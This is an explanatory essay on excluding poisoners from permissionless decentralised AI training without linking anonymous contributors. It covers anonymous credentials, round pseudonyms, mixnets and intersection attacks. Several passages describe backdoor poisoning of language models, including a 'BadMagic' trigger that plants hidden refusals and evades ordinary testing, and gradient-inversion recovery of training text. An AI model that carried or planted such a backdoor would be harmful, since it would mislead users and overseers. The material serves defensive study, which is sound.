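# Banning poisoners from decentralised AI training without linking updates to identities

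## What banning an anonymous contributor would require

In decentralised training, many separate parties, who need not trust one another, build one AI model together. Each party computes on its own machines and sends the results over the internet to be combined into the shared model. Some parties may want to damage it. A website can ban vandals by closing their accounts because an account links a person's actions. This doesn't work when contributors are anonymous, especially if the system is meant to prevent anyone from telling that two contributions came from the same person.

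In other settings, cryptographers have anonymous blacklists, which shut out misbehaving users without revealing who they are. More recently, researchers have asked whether such lists can protect a model during training. *WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu, 2026) and *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) are two attempts.

### Training a model from outsiders' updates

A model can be treated as a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps so that the model makes smaller errors on example data. In decentralised training, outside contributors, who can be people or organisations, compute these adjustments. Each contributor downloads the current parameters, trains on some data, and sends back an update, which is the resulting change to the parameters. Engineers also call an update a gradient or pseudo-gradient. A coordinator checks the updates and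 combines them, usually by averaging. Everyone then starts again from the new parameters, and each such cycle is called a round.

The largest run of this kind that also let strangers in is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, described in March 2026. The contributors trained a language model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over ordinary internet connections. In round t, each contributor copied the shared parameters θₜ, ran 30 training steps on its assigned share of the data, and ended up with its own slightly different parameters. Subtracting these from θₜ gave its update Δ. A full update would have been far too big to send every round, so the contributor sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded each to two bits, and carried most of the unsent remainder over to later rounds. With n updates chosen for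 the round, the shared model then changed like this:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here α is a step size, which the team kept at 1 for most of the run. A round took about twenty minutes of computing and just over a minute of communication.

Anyone with eight top-end Nvidia GPUs could join the Covenant-72B run. Contributors registered on a blockchain called Bittensor and received an ID number there, but nobody checked who they were. The coordinating software, Gauntlet, came from an earlier, smaller run. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) stress in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* that joining that run took no approval or identification. Each Covenant-72B contributor put its updates in its own cloud storage bucket, whose location every other participant could see. A validator acted as coordinator, scoring the updates and choosing up to 20 per round to average.

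On average, 24.4 contributors were active at each step, and updates from 16.9 of them went into the model. The team kept more contributors active than there were places so that a replacement was always ready, and the validator also rejected updates that were broken, weak or apparently copied. The seven or eight left out at each step therefore can't be assumed to be attackers.

At least 70 unique IDs appeared on the blockchain over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because they tracked only IDs and an ID can change hands. But one party can also register several times, an abuse the Gauntlet paper discusses, so the number of separate people or firms behind those 70 IDs could be smaller or larger. Identities that one party holds and presents as different contributors are known as sybil identities.

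Earlier internet-wide runs mostly avoided the issue by admitting only contributors on an approved list, so banning one only required removing it from the list. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, used up to 14 approved machines or clusters at once, and the 40-billion-parameter Psyche Consilience also had a whitelist.

Some runs are only partly open. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run as permissionless, with 330 contributor nodes that joined 669 times and left 607 times. Yet every node had to pass through an "Authorizer", a service under the operator's control that verified the node's software before letting it in, and only the operator's own nodes did the averaging. Someone also held power over the network used for Covenant-72B, despite that run's openness. After the run its makers, Covenant AI, left Bittensor, and according to The Block's *'It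 is decentralization theatre'*, the company's founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of asserting control over Covenant's part of the network, though this is only one side's account of the dispute. Somebody usually controls who can join a run, and banning an anonymous contributor requires some form of that control.

### Poison, backdoors and honest mistakes

Poisoning means sending updates meant to damage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it. A crude attack sends an update with extremely large numbers, and even one such update can ruin the average. Covenant-72B guarded against this by rescaling each update relative to the median update size.

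A backdoor is harder to deal with. It is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that lists the advantages of digital technology in the classroom, but refuses the same question when it contains the nonsense word "BadMagic". The attacker creates this backdoor by inserting the trigger into some training instructions and replacing the answers with a refusal. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out. A refusal also looks like caution, which is acceptable behaviour in a chatbot.

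Biswas and colleagues measured the effect of one attacker on a network of 16 nodes with no coordinator, in which each node averaged its neighbours' work into its own. With no defence, the worst-affected honest node ended up refusing as many as 78% of the prompts that carried the trigger, against 5% when nobody attacked. The figure barely changed for the first twelve rounds and then climbed steeply, so anyone watching only the behaviour of the honest models would have noticed the poisoning long after it began.

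Many bad updates do not come from attackers. A contributor may upload too late, use the wrong format, or train from an out-of-date copy of the model. On a run that pays for good work, as Gauntlet does, someone acting in good faith may adjust the settings to earn more and make the results worse. Protocols therefore act on faults, which are events that the rules count against a contributor regardless of intent, such as a rejected update or a second update in the same round. Accidental faults are a reason for leniency. Mishra and colleagues argue that unmasking someone after a single event may go too far, since an honest contributor can exceed a size limit by accident.

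### What contributors may want to hide

A contributor may want to hide its identity, the fact that it took part in a particular round, which updates are its own, or the data it trained on. Some of these can be hidden while others are public. Contributors to Covenant-72B did not have to give their names, but each one's ID worked as a lasting pseudonym, a name or number that a contributor acts under without revealing its identity. Anyone could collect all the updates made under one ID. The training data was mostly public web text, so it needed little protection. If a group of hospitals trains a model on a rare disease, its membership may be public while the records are secret, and a hospital's taking part one week and not the next could suggest when it had patients.

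Two actions are unlinkable when an observer cannot tell whether the same contributor took both. An update's anonymity set is the group of contributors who, as far as an observer can tell, could have sent it. Even if Covenant-72B had hidden its senders perfectly, each update's anonymity set would have contained only about two dozen active contributors.

Keeping data on a contributor's own machine does not fully protect it, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. If a layer multiplies its inputs X by weights W, the gradient for W equals Xᵀ times an error signal, so the gradient is a mixture of the inputs. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses this to recover text. The attack checks which words fit the space that the gradient spans and strings them into candidate sentences. It then computes the gradient each sentence would have caused and looks for the handful of sentences whose gradients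 best add up to the observed one. On film reviews, with 16 reviews mixed into one gradient from the model GPT-J-6B, the reconstructions scored 76.4 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the originals, compared with 31.6 for the best earlier method. The attack also recovered substantial information after several local training steps.

This leak is a serious worry for a hospital fine-tuning on small batches of text, but how much it matters for a big open run like Covenant-72B is mostly an open question. Each Covenant-72B update combined 30 steps of 192 text sequences, or 5,760 sequences in total, and was then drastically compressed. Li and Li tested mixtures of up to 128 texts, and they name heavy compression and noise among the things likely to hurt their method. For images, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated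 Learning*, judge reconstruction improbable on modern, realistic set-ups, even when the update comes from a single picture.

The standard protection is secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. One common version uses random masks that cancel when the updates are added. Suppose three contributors hold the updates 2, 5 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 10 for the first and second contributors, 3 for the first and third, and 6 for the second and third, the contributors send 2 + 10 + 3 = 15, 5 − 10 + 6 = 1, and 1 − 3 − 6 = −8. Each number on its own is meaningless to the coordinator, but they add up to 8, as do the true updates. (Real protocols also add a further mask per contributor and handle contributors who drop out.) The coordinator can therefore no longer look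 for poison in any single update. Input validation makes up for a little of this loss by checking that a hidden update obeys a stated rule, such as a limit on its size, without revealing the update.

### Naming, linking, counting, excluding

An account system gives its operator four separate powers. Naming is finding out which person or organisation sent an update. Linking is telling that two updates came from the same contributor, even without knowing who that is. Counting is tallying one contributor's faults. Excluding is refusing that contributor's further updates.

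Linking, counting, excluding and naming can be separated in practice. Covenant-72B's validator could link, count and exclude without knowing anyone's name. In VeilFL, committees link and count only a contributor's confirmed faults, and the contributor's name is revealed only after a set number of them. WhiteCloak excludes contributors without naming them. A small example shows how a system can exclude someone without linking, counting or naming.

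Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only contributors to a training run. Before training begins, an issuer decides who may take part and gives each of them a credential. The credential is a signature on a secret number that only its holder knows, and it lets the holder prove the right to take part without giving a name. In every round, each contributor uses the secret to compute a round pseudonym, which stays the same within that round and is different in every other round. If Ben sends two updates in one round, the coordinator notices that they carry the same pseudonym, but it can't use the pseudonyms to link his updates across rounds.

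| Round | Ana | Ben | Chloe | What the coordinator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 18 | 40 | Three acceptable updates, from 18, 40 and 71 |
| 2 | 05 | 62 | 93 | Acceptable updates from 05 and 93; 62 breaks the size limit and goes on the blacklist |
| 3 | 27 | no valid proof | 88 | Two acceptable updates, from 27 and 88 |

From round 3 on, every update must come with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is roughly that the sender holds a credential from the issuer, that their pseudonym for this round comes from that credential's secret, and that the blacklisted pseudonym 62 does not. Ana and Chloe can prove this, but Ben can no longer contribute because pseudonym 62 came from his secret.

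The coordinator does not know that 62 was Ben. It cannot tell which of the three updates in round 1 was his, or whether 27 in the last round had been 05 or 93 in the round before. It also does not count each contributor's entries on the list, because one is enough for a ban. A more lenient rule could let people stay until they have, for example, three entries. Each contributor would then prove privately that fewer than three entries are its own, and the coordinator would still not learn anyone's total.

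Exclusion still reveals some information. If all three always turn up when they can, the coordinator knows that the two senders in round 3 are the two who behaved in round 2, but not which is which. If it can also see whose computer has stopped sending updates, it can identify Ben by elimination. Both clues would reveal little among thousands of contributors, but Covenant-72B, with about 24 active at a time, is small enough for them to be a concern.

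### Five conditions

The example took several things for granted. Spelled out, a coordinator can ban poisoners while honest contributors' updates stay unlinkable if:

1. each contributor has one credential and no more;
2. updates do not give away their sender;
3. the ban works without linking anyone's updates;
4. there is reliable evidence of a fault;
5. a banned contributor cannot return under a new name.

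If Ben had held two credentials, the blacklist would have stopped only one, and he would have carried on with the other. Lu and colleagues rely on the issuer to give each client a single ID. Mishra and colleagues put sybil registration and credential lending outside the scope of their protocol. Both choices are reasonable in a protocol paper, but they leave the first condition to whoever registers clients.

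The second condition is that nothing sent with the credential links a contributor's updates to each other. Ana's fresh pseudonyms are useless if her updates always arrive from the same internet address or have a recognisable pattern in their numbers. Each Covenant-72B contributor uploaded to its own bucket, so the address alone was enough to link its updates. *AnoFel* (2023) had already combined anonymous registration with updates that nobody could trace back to the client. VeilFL's credentials hide the sender, but it relies on a separate anonymous channel, such as a mixnet, to hide network addresses. A mixnet passes messages through relays that shuffle them.

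An ordinary ban does not work on anonymous contributors, so the third condition needs a special mechanism. Lu and colleagues point out that if contributors take a new credential each round, the coordinator can block a credential used to misbehave, but its owner will return with another in the next round. A permanent pseudonym is a simple fix, but it links every update an honest contributor sends. Ana and Chloe instead used a proof about a contributor's past that does not disclose that past.

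In the example, the evidence against a contributor was an update that exceeded a size limit, which a machine can check. A careful poisoner stays below the limit. Mishra and colleagues say they don't protect against harmful updates within their bound, and these may well include backdoors. An honest contributor with a faulty machine could also exceed the limit and end up on the list with Ben.

An issuer can meet the first condition and still fail the fifth. It might allow each account only one active credential but give Ben a new one next month, when he opens another account with a different email address. The blacklist blocks only a secret number, so whether it keeps Ben out depends on how the issuer tells people apart when they register and how hard or expensive it would be for him to get a second identity.

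## Unlinkable pseudonyms and anonymous credentials

The idea that Ana could be 71 in one round and 05 in the next, and still prove that she belongs, goes back to cryptographer David Chaum's *Security Without Identification* (1985), an article about shops, banks and government offices. Organisations knew people by the same few details, such as a name and date of birth or a national identity number, so any two of them could merge their files. Chaum worried about this record-matching and expected computers to turn it into a "dossier society".

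### A different name for every organisation

Chaum wanted each person to deal with each organisation under a different number, a "digital pseudonym". In his illustration, one person is 451 to one organisation and 314 to another, and the two organisations cannot discover that they share a customer by comparing files. A person could use a one-time pseudonym for a shop purchase but would need a lasting one for a bank account.

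People also have to carry facts between organisations, such as when an insurer wants a doctor's confirmation that an applicant is healthy. Chaum explained how this could work with paper. Ana writes all her pseudonyms on one slip and puts it, with a sheet of carbon paper, into an envelope whose window exposes only 451. The doctor stamps the outside with a repeating pattern that means "healthy", and the carbon paper copies the pattern all over the slip. Ana then moves the slip to an envelope whose window exposes only 314 and a bit of the pattern beside it. The insurer can see that 314 is healthy but learns nothing about 451. The stamp is a credential, which Ana has moved from one pseudonym to another.

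Chaum pointed out that everybody pays when some people misuse credit, insurance or social services. He proposed to prevent this by limiting each person to one pseudonym per organisation. The obvious alternative was to link records even more tightly, perhaps with identity cards or fingerprints, which he thought many people would find unacceptable. In his scheme, each organisation has its own zone on the slip, with room for one pseudonym in indelible ink. To stop people from using two slips, an "is-a-person" organisation takes a thumbprint, checks that it isn't already on file, and signs one slip per thumb. Other organisations refuse slips without that signature. Chaum thought the collection of prints was fairly harmless because its keeper could not link them with anything. But the limit depends on a physical check that his cryptography could not replace.

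Chaum also proposed a way to punish abuse. Organisations would regularly issue "no serious abuse" credentials, and every member organisation might refuse to serve anyone who could not produce one. Unlike with a blacklist, people would have to prove their own good conduct, so nobody would need to search for marks against them. Chaum wanted a delay before the penalty took effect, to leave time for correcting mistakes or for a formal appeal. Someone wrongly accused could show that the offending pseudonym was not among those obtainable under their thumbprint. He conceded that such a system can only block further transactions after an abuse, and that a determined offender can always go "underground".

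The penalty works only if an organisation can recognise the person it wants to punish when they return. Chaum's organisations could do this because each knew its customers by lasting pseudonyms. He suggested changing pseudonyms perhaps once a year to shed outdated information.

### Signing a number without seeing it

A blind signature, the digital counterpart of the carbon-lined envelope, lets someone sign something without seeing it. *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983) introduced it for electronic money. Chaum's version uses RSA, a signature method based on remainders, and every step can be followed using small numbers.

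An issuer publishes the numbers n = 33 and e = 3 and keeps d = 7 secret. To sign a message, the issuer raises it to the 7th power and keeps only the remainder after division by 33 (written "mod 33"). Anyone can check the signature by cubing it mod 33 and comparing the result with the message. This works because 3 × 7 = 21, and any number raised to the 21st power equals itself mod 33.

Ana wants a signature on the message 4 without letting the issuer see the 4.

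1. She picks a secret blinding factor, 5, and cubes it: 5³ = 125, which is 26 mod 33.
2. She multiplies the message by the result: 4 × 26 = 104, which is 5 mod 33. She sends this 5 to the issuer. (It equals the blinding factor only by coincidence.)
3. The issuer signs what it sees: 5⁷ = 78,125, which is 14 mod 33. It returns 14.
4. Ana divides by her blinding factor. Dividing by 5 mod 33 means multiplying by 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which is 1 mod 33. So she computes 14 × 20 = 280, which is 16 mod 33.

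The issuer would have got the same 16 by signing 4 directly, since 4⁷ = 16,384, which is 16 mod 33. The signature also passes the check, since 16³ = 4,096, which is 4 mod 33. Blinding works here because the issuer's 7th power turns 4 × 5³ into 4⁷ × 5²¹, and 5²¹ is 5 mod 33, so dividing by 5 leaves 4⁷.

The issuer cannot work out afterwards that the 5 it signed belonged to the message 4. If Ana's message had been 2 and her blinding factor 13, she would also have sent 5, because 13³ is 19 mod 33 and 2 × 19 = 38, which is 5 mod 33. For every message that shares no factor with 33, exactly one blinding factor gives 5, and all blinding factors are equally likely, so no amount of computing power helps the issuer tell which message was Ana's. Chaum called this kind of privacy "unconditional".

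The issuer's protection is weaker. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11, multiply 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, and find the secret key, 7, which gives 1 mod 20 when multiplied by 3. A forger could also cube every number below 33 until one gives 4 mod 33. Real keys must be long enough to make both factoring and guessing infeasible. Chaum's had 200 digits in 1985, but computers can now factor numbers of that length, and today's RSA keys usually have more than 600.

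Even a long key does not prevent one kind of forgery. A forger can pick a number to serve as the signature, say 16, cube it to get 4, and present 4 as a signed message. Chaum therefore accepted only messages made of a string of digits written twice. The cube of a randomly chosen number almost never has that form.

In a training run, the issuer could blindly sign a random number for each contributor before every round. The contributor would attach the unblinded number and its signature to an update, and the coordinator would know that the sender had a right to take part but not who it was. To stop anyone from using a number twice, the coordinator would keep a list of accepted numbers, as Chaum's bank kept a list of spent notes. The drawback is that a contributor needs a thousand signatures to take part in a thousand rounds, because showing the same one twice would link the two updates.

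### One secret behind every pseudonym

*A Secure and Privacy-Protecting Protocol for Transmitting Personal Information Between Organizations* (Chaum and Evertse, 1986) gives a mathematical version of the window envelopes. Each person has at most one pseudonym with each organisation, and can show only credentials that an organisation gave them. Even if all the organisations cooperate, they learn nothing from the protocol's messages about which pseudonyms belong to the same person.

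A central "signature authority" holds the only RSA signing key and gives each person a number u. For each organisation, the person picks a random r and uses u × rᵇ as the pseudonym, where b is the product of the public exponents for all the kinds of credential in the system. With the small key from above and a single kind of credential, b is 3. Suppose Ana's u is 4 and she picks 5 as her r for the doctor and 8 for the insurer. Her pseudonyms are 4 × 5³, which is 5 mod 33, and 4 × 8³, which is 2. The doctor has the authority sign her pseudonym, 5, and gives her the signature, 14. Working mod 33, she divides 14 by her r for the doctor, also 5, to get 16, then multiplies by her r for the insurer, 8, to get 29. This is a valid signature on her insurer pseudonym, 2, because 29³ is 2 mod 33. The insurer can check it without seeing her doctor pseudonym or the original signature.

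Someone could try to cheat by leaving out u: they could take 8, present 8³ = 17 mod 33 as a pseudonym, and offer 8 as the credential on it, although nobody had issued one. Chaum and Evertse prevent this with a spot check. The person sends the authority a batch of disguised building blocks, and the authority picks half of them at random and asks how the person made them. Only the other half goes into the pseudonym's certificate. In their idealised model of RSA, the chance of getting away with a false pseudonym falls exponentially with the amount of checking. They argue that no such system can avoid leaking information through the times at which people obtain and show their credentials. If only one person collects a credential on Monday and only one shows it on Tuesday, an observer can link the two events.

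Since u was only a number that the authority handed out, people had little reason to guard it. In *Pseudonym Systems*, Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues (1999) objected that earlier schemes did little to stop users from sharing credentials, for instance by passing one for an online subscription to all their friends. They proposed tying all of a user's pseudonyms to one master secret that the user would hate to lose, such as the key they use to sign legal and financial documents. Anyone who lends a credential then also lends the power to sign contracts in their name.

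The construction relies on groups in which raising a number to a power is easy but recovering the exponent from the result, called the discrete logarithm problem, is infeasible as far as anyone knows. If u is the master secret, a pseudonym consists of a random base a and its power aᵘ. The user and the organisation choose the base together so that neither controls it.

To move a credential, Ana has to prove that two such pairs, (a, aᵘ) and (b, bᵘ), contain the same u without revealing it. She picks a random r and sends aʳ and bʳ. The other side replies with a random number c, and she answers with y = r + cu. The other side checks that aʸ = aʳ × (aᵘ)ᶜ and that bʸ = bʳ × (bᵘ)ᶜ. If the two exponents were different, at most one value of c would let her pass both checks, and she would have had to guess it before sending anything. Her answer doesn't reveal u because the random r masks it. She can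 also compute c herself as a hash (a scrambled digest) of her first two values, so that the proof needs no exchange and can be attached to a message. To avoid linking her pseudonyms, she uses the proof on the new pair and a disguised copy of the old one, without showing the old pair itself.

Lysyanskaya and colleagues admit that they can only discourage sharing, not prevent it. The deterrent also depends on a certification authority that checks each user's real identity and master key at registration. A dishonest authority could do little harm beyond refusing service or letting in invented users, who have nothing to lose if their secret gets out. Invented users are a serious danger to a training run, because a poisoner who controls twenty of them would willingly share secrets among them.

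Like a blind signature, each credential in their practical scheme worked only once, because a second showing could be linked to the first. They could make credentials reusable only if the issuing organisation helped to check them each time.

### Showing one credential many times

Later credentials removed this limit by letting the holder disguise the signature differently each time they use it. A leading example is BBS, which VeilFL uses and which is named after its inventors Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) is a draft internet specification for it.

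The holder's secret u goes into a number C = g × h₁ᵘ × h₂ˢ, where g, h₁ and h₂ are public elements of a group and s is random. The issuer, whose secret key is k, picks a random number t and computes

A = C^(1/(k + t)).

The credential is the pair A and t. The issuer never has to learn u. Ana sends only h₁ᵘ × h₂ˢ, where the random s completely hides u, and proves that she formed it correctly. The issuer multiplies it by g and signs. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) defines an extension for this kind of blind signing, which developed from the idea of the carbon-lined envelope.

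If Ana showed A itself, it would serve as a permanent name tag. She therefore picks two new random numbers r₁ and r₂ each time and sends these three values:

- D = C^(r₂)
- A′ = A^(r₁r₂)
- B′ = D^(r₁) × A′^(−t)

For a genuine credential, B′ is A′ raised to the issuer's secret power k. This follows from A^(k + t) = C, which gives Aᵏ = C × A^(−t). Raising both sides to the power r₁r₂ then gives A′ᵏ = B′. The coordinator does not know k, but it can test this relation using the issuer's public key and a pairing, a function that compares exponents across two groups. Ana adds a zero-knowledge proof that D comes from a C of the right form and that she knows the numbers in it.

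With fresh r₁ and r₂, A′ and D are two random group elements regardless of the original credential, and A′ determines B′. Therefore, even an issuer that kept every A and t it gave out could not tell whose credential it was looking at.

Tessaro, a cryptographer who has worked on the security of BBS, describes such purpose-built signatures as lightweight but less flexible than general zero-knowledge proofs, which work with any credential format but are slower and more complex. A training run mostly requires proof that the sender is a member, so the lost flexibility may not matter much.

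### A pseudonym for each round

If contributors had only a BBS credential, Ben could send a hundred updates in one round, each with a freshly disguised credential, and the coordinator would take them for the work of a hundred contributors. Each contributor therefore needs a pseudonym that stays the same within a round, and a different one for each round, just as Chaum proposed a different pseudonym for each organisation a person deals with.

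Mishra and colleagues compute it as

N = H(round)ᵘ,

where u is the secret inside the credential and H is a hash function that turns the round's public description into an element of the group. Everyone starts from the same base in a given round and raises it to their own secret power. The zero-knowledge proof also covers N, and so guarantees that the exponent is the u that the issuer signed. Without it, Ben could send any number he liked as his pseudonym.

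For a small example, take remainders after division by 23, and suppose that H gives 2 for the first round and 3 for the second.

| Contributor | Secret u | Round 1: 2ᵘ mod 23 | Round 2: 3ᵘ mod 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Chloe | 6 | 18 | 16 |

If Ben sends two updates in round 1, both carry 13, however he disguises his credential. The powers of 2 take 11 different values here before they repeat, so two different secrets from 1 to 10 always give different pseudonyms, and Ana's can't match Ben's by accident. Real systems also use groups with a prime number of elements, where the same holds, so a repeated pseudonym in a round proves a repeated secret. If Ben lends his credential to a friend, the two of them still share only one pseudonym per round.

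The numbers in this example are too small to give any privacy across rounds. An observer can notice that 2⁸ = 256, which is 3 mod 23, so the round 2 base is the 8th power of the round 1 base. Raising each round 1 pseudonym to the 8th power then gives its owner's round 2 pseudonym: 8 becomes 4, 13 becomes 2, and 18 becomes 16. H therefore has to produce group elements directly, because if it chose an exponent and raised a fixed number to it, everyone would know how the bases were related. In the group that Mishra and colleagues use for their prototype, the number of elements has 77 digits, and nobody knows how to find the relation by search.

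An observer might not need to find the secret, though, because they only want to know whether the same secret produced both pseudonyms. Call the first round's base h and the second's hᵛ, where nobody knows v. Ana's pseudonyms are then hᵘ and hᵘᵛ. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption is that someone who sees h, hᵛ and hᵘ cannot tell hᵘᵛ from a random element of the group noticeably better than by guessing. If it holds, nobody can match Ana's pseudonym in round 1 with her pseudonym in round 2, and seeing her pseudonyms from other rounds doesn't help.

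Cryptographers have relied on this assumption for decades but have not proved it, so the privacy is weaker than Chaum's unconditional kind. A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms and so link every round pseudonym that anyone had kept. Kalos and Bernstein (2026) suggest a partial remedy in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, a draft specification of pseudonyms of the same type. Each holder gets a list of secrets, and the formula combines them differently for each context. The pseudonyms should then stay unlinkable, even to a quantum computer, as long as there are fewer of them than secrets on the list, though the draft does not yet prove this. A contributor to a run of several thousand rounds would also need several thousand secrets and would have to send a correspondingly larger proof with every update. A quantum computer could not link the disguised BBS credentials, so the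 pseudonyms are the weaker part of the scheme.

The label that goes into H determines how much the coordinator can link. If the label is the project's name, each contributor has one pseudonym throughout the project, so the coordinator can link all of that contributor's updates but cannot connect them with work for another project. If the label changes every day, the coordinator can link only updates made on the same day. The label must also be the same for everyone and never be reused. A coordinator who reused a label would get the old pseudonyms back and could link the two rounds, and one who gave Ana her own label could identify her update. In VeilFL, both servers that collect updates sign each round's description, and a public log accepts only one description for each round number.

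### Nothing for a ban to hold on to

In the three-round example, only the extra proof required from round 3 on kept Ben out. Blocking pseudonym 62 alone would not have stopped him, because it expired at the end of its round. The issuer could cancel Ben's credential if it knew that 62 was his, but the design is meant to prevent it from knowing this.

Milder responses fail for the same reason. A coordinator might want to overlook a contributor's first bad update and act on the third. But Mishra and colleagues point out that if it rejects three updates in three rounds, it cannot tell whether they came from one contributor or three.

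One solution is to let a monitor link each participant's pseudonyms. Kalos and Bernstein imagine a market in hazardous chemicals where buyers use a different pseudonym with each seller but must reveal their secret to a monitor, who can then add up their purchases. A training run could also appoint a monitor, but the monitor could link every honest contributor's updates, and contributors would have to trust it never to do so.

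Chaum's "no serious abuse" credentials look more promising. The coordinator could give one to every pseudonym that behaved in round 2, and contributors would carry it over to their new pseudonyms in round 3. Ben would not get one. But honest contributors sometimes miss a round, and if the coordinator lets them back in with a credential from round 1, Ben could use his own round 1 credential to return too. The coordinator would also have to judge every update before the next round began, which in Covenant-72B would have meant about every twenty minutes. The backdoor that Biswas and colleagues studied hardly showed for twelve rounds. By then Ben could have used a dozen pseudonyms, all of them expired, and the coordinator couldn't tell his next one from anyone else's.

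## Hiding where an update comes from, and updates that identify their sender

Ana's fresh pseudonyms hide nothing if her computer sends updates directly to the coordinator, because internet traffic includes the sender's address so that the recipient can reply.

Ana could use a relay, such as a VPN service, but the relay's operator would know which updates were hers. Anyone watching the relay could find out too, by noticing that a large file went in from her address and another of the same size came out a few seconds later.

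### How a mix works

Chaum (1981), in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, designed a relay called a mix that avoids both problems. A mix hides which incoming message became which outgoing one. Chaum assumed that anyone could see where every message on the network came from and went, and could add, remove or change messages.

Each mix has a public key that anyone can use to seal a message and a private key that only the mix can use to open it. Suppose updates pass through three mixes. Ana seals her update for the coordinator, seals the result for mix 3, seals that for mix 2, and seals the whole package for mix 1. Each mix removes one layer and forwards what is inside. Mix 1 receives the package from Ana but cannot read the update, and mix 3 forwards the update to the coordinator but cannot identify who sent it.

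An observer could still follow an encrypted package by its size or by when it passed through, so all packages are the same size and a mix handles them in batches. The mix waits until the whole batch has arrived, removes a layer of encryption from each package, and sends them all out sorted by their encrypted contents. Since encrypted data looks random, this order is unrelated to the order of arrival.

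Each layer also contains a random string, which the mix throws away. Without it, an observer could seal an outgoing package again with the mix's public key and see which incoming package it matched. A mix must also refuse to process the same package twice. Otherwise an attacker could copy Ana's sealed package, add it to the next batch, and identify her item as the only one that came out both times.

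One honest mix is enough to hide who sent a package. If mixes 1 and 3 secretly work for the coordinator, they can follow Ana's package into mix 2 and see everything that comes out, but they can't tell which outgoing package is hers. If all three collude, they can trace everyone. Chaum proposed using mixes to turn a list of approved applicants into a list of pseudonyms that nobody could match to the applicants. If someone then failed to pay a debt, each mix in turn could reveal its random string for that one application, which would expose only the debtor. The mixes in a training run could trace a poisoner in the same way, but they could just as easily agree to trace an honest contributor.

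### The cost of mixing Covenant-72B's updates

Mixes were meant for e-mail, and the updates in Covenant-72B were far larger than that. Contributors sent 64 of every 4,096 values, and Lidin and colleagues used 14 bits for each, 2 for the value itself and 12 for its position. For 72 billion parameters, this comes to

72 × 10⁹ × (64 / 4,096) × 14 ≈ 15.8 billion bits,

or about 2 GB per update. The 24.4 contributors active on average would together send about 384 billion bits per round. Spread over twenty minutes, that is 320 million bits per second (Mb/s) into each mix and the same out again, which an ordinary rented server can manage. The updates also need little padding, because everyone sends the same number of values.

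The average doesn't show the rush at the end of each round, when all contributors finish computing at about the same time. A mix can't send anything on until it has the whole batch. Passing on a batch takes 38 seconds over a 10,000 Mb/s connection, so three mixes would add almost two minutes to each round, a noticeable but not prohibitive delay.

Contributors could also do the mixing themselves. In *UnlinkableDFL*, Feng, Grübl and colleagues (2026) built such a system for training without a coordinator. Each participant cuts its update into equal fragments and sends them through other participants along separate random routes, adding random delays and dummy packets. In their tests, an attacker who only watched the network could do no better than guess who had sent a fragment. They did not consider attackers who delay or drop packets, or who flood the network with their own. The system also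 adds traffic, since every fragment travels over several participants' connections rather than one.

### Two dozen possible senders

Even a perfect mix hides Ana only among the people whose messages share her batch. Anonymity is often measured by the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one sender. With n equally likely senders this is log₂ n, measured in bits. The 24 contributors of a typical Covenant-72B round give at most 4.6 bits, whereas a thousand would give 10. The true figure may be lower, because one party can hold several IDs. If one party controlled 20 of the 24, it would recognise its own updates and have to distinguish only the other four senders, who would have 2 bits of anonymity.

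Attendance can shrink the group further. Suppose that one contributor's updates are recognisable because they always improve the model's Finnish. The coordinator does not know who sends them, but it can see who is connected in each round, and anyone who is absent when a Finnish update arrives cannot be the sender. If each of the other 23 contributors is present in 90% of rounds, independently of one another, then the expected number who were there on all of k such occasions is

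23 × 0.9ᵏ.

This leaves about 8 other candidates after ten occasions, 3 after twenty, and 1 after thirty. If everyone who is connected always sends an update, rounds without a Finnish update also help the coordinator, because the sender must have been absent. If the sender, like the other contributors, attends 90% of rounds, another contributor's attendance matches the sender's in a given round with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and about one other candidate is left after sixteen rounds.

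This is known as an intersection attack. Real absences are harder for the attacker to exploit, since two machines in the same data centre may always fail together and so remain indistinguishable. But at least 70 IDs took part in Covenant-72B, with only about 24 active at a time, so many contributors must have joined late or left early, and the coordinator learns something from every arrival or departure.

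Chaum's remedy was for everyone to send the same number of messages in every batch, adding dummies when they had too few real ones. In a training run, a dummy would take 2 GB of upload but no computing. The coordinator could discard it and would learn only that someone had skipped the round. But a contributor whose machine has crashed cannot send a dummy, so some absences would still be visible.

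### AnoFel: anonymous members and encrypted updates

*AnoFel* (Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, final version 2025) combines anonymous membership with secure aggregation. One of its examples is a medical study using fitness tracker data, where merely taking part could reveal that someone is ill.

Contributors and the coordinator communicate only through a public bulletin board, a list where entries can be added but never removed. To register, Ana gets her dataset signed by its source, such as a hospital or the maker of her watch. She then posts a commitment, a scrambled value that fixes her dataset and key without revealing them. She also posts a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that an approved source signed the dataset but not which one.

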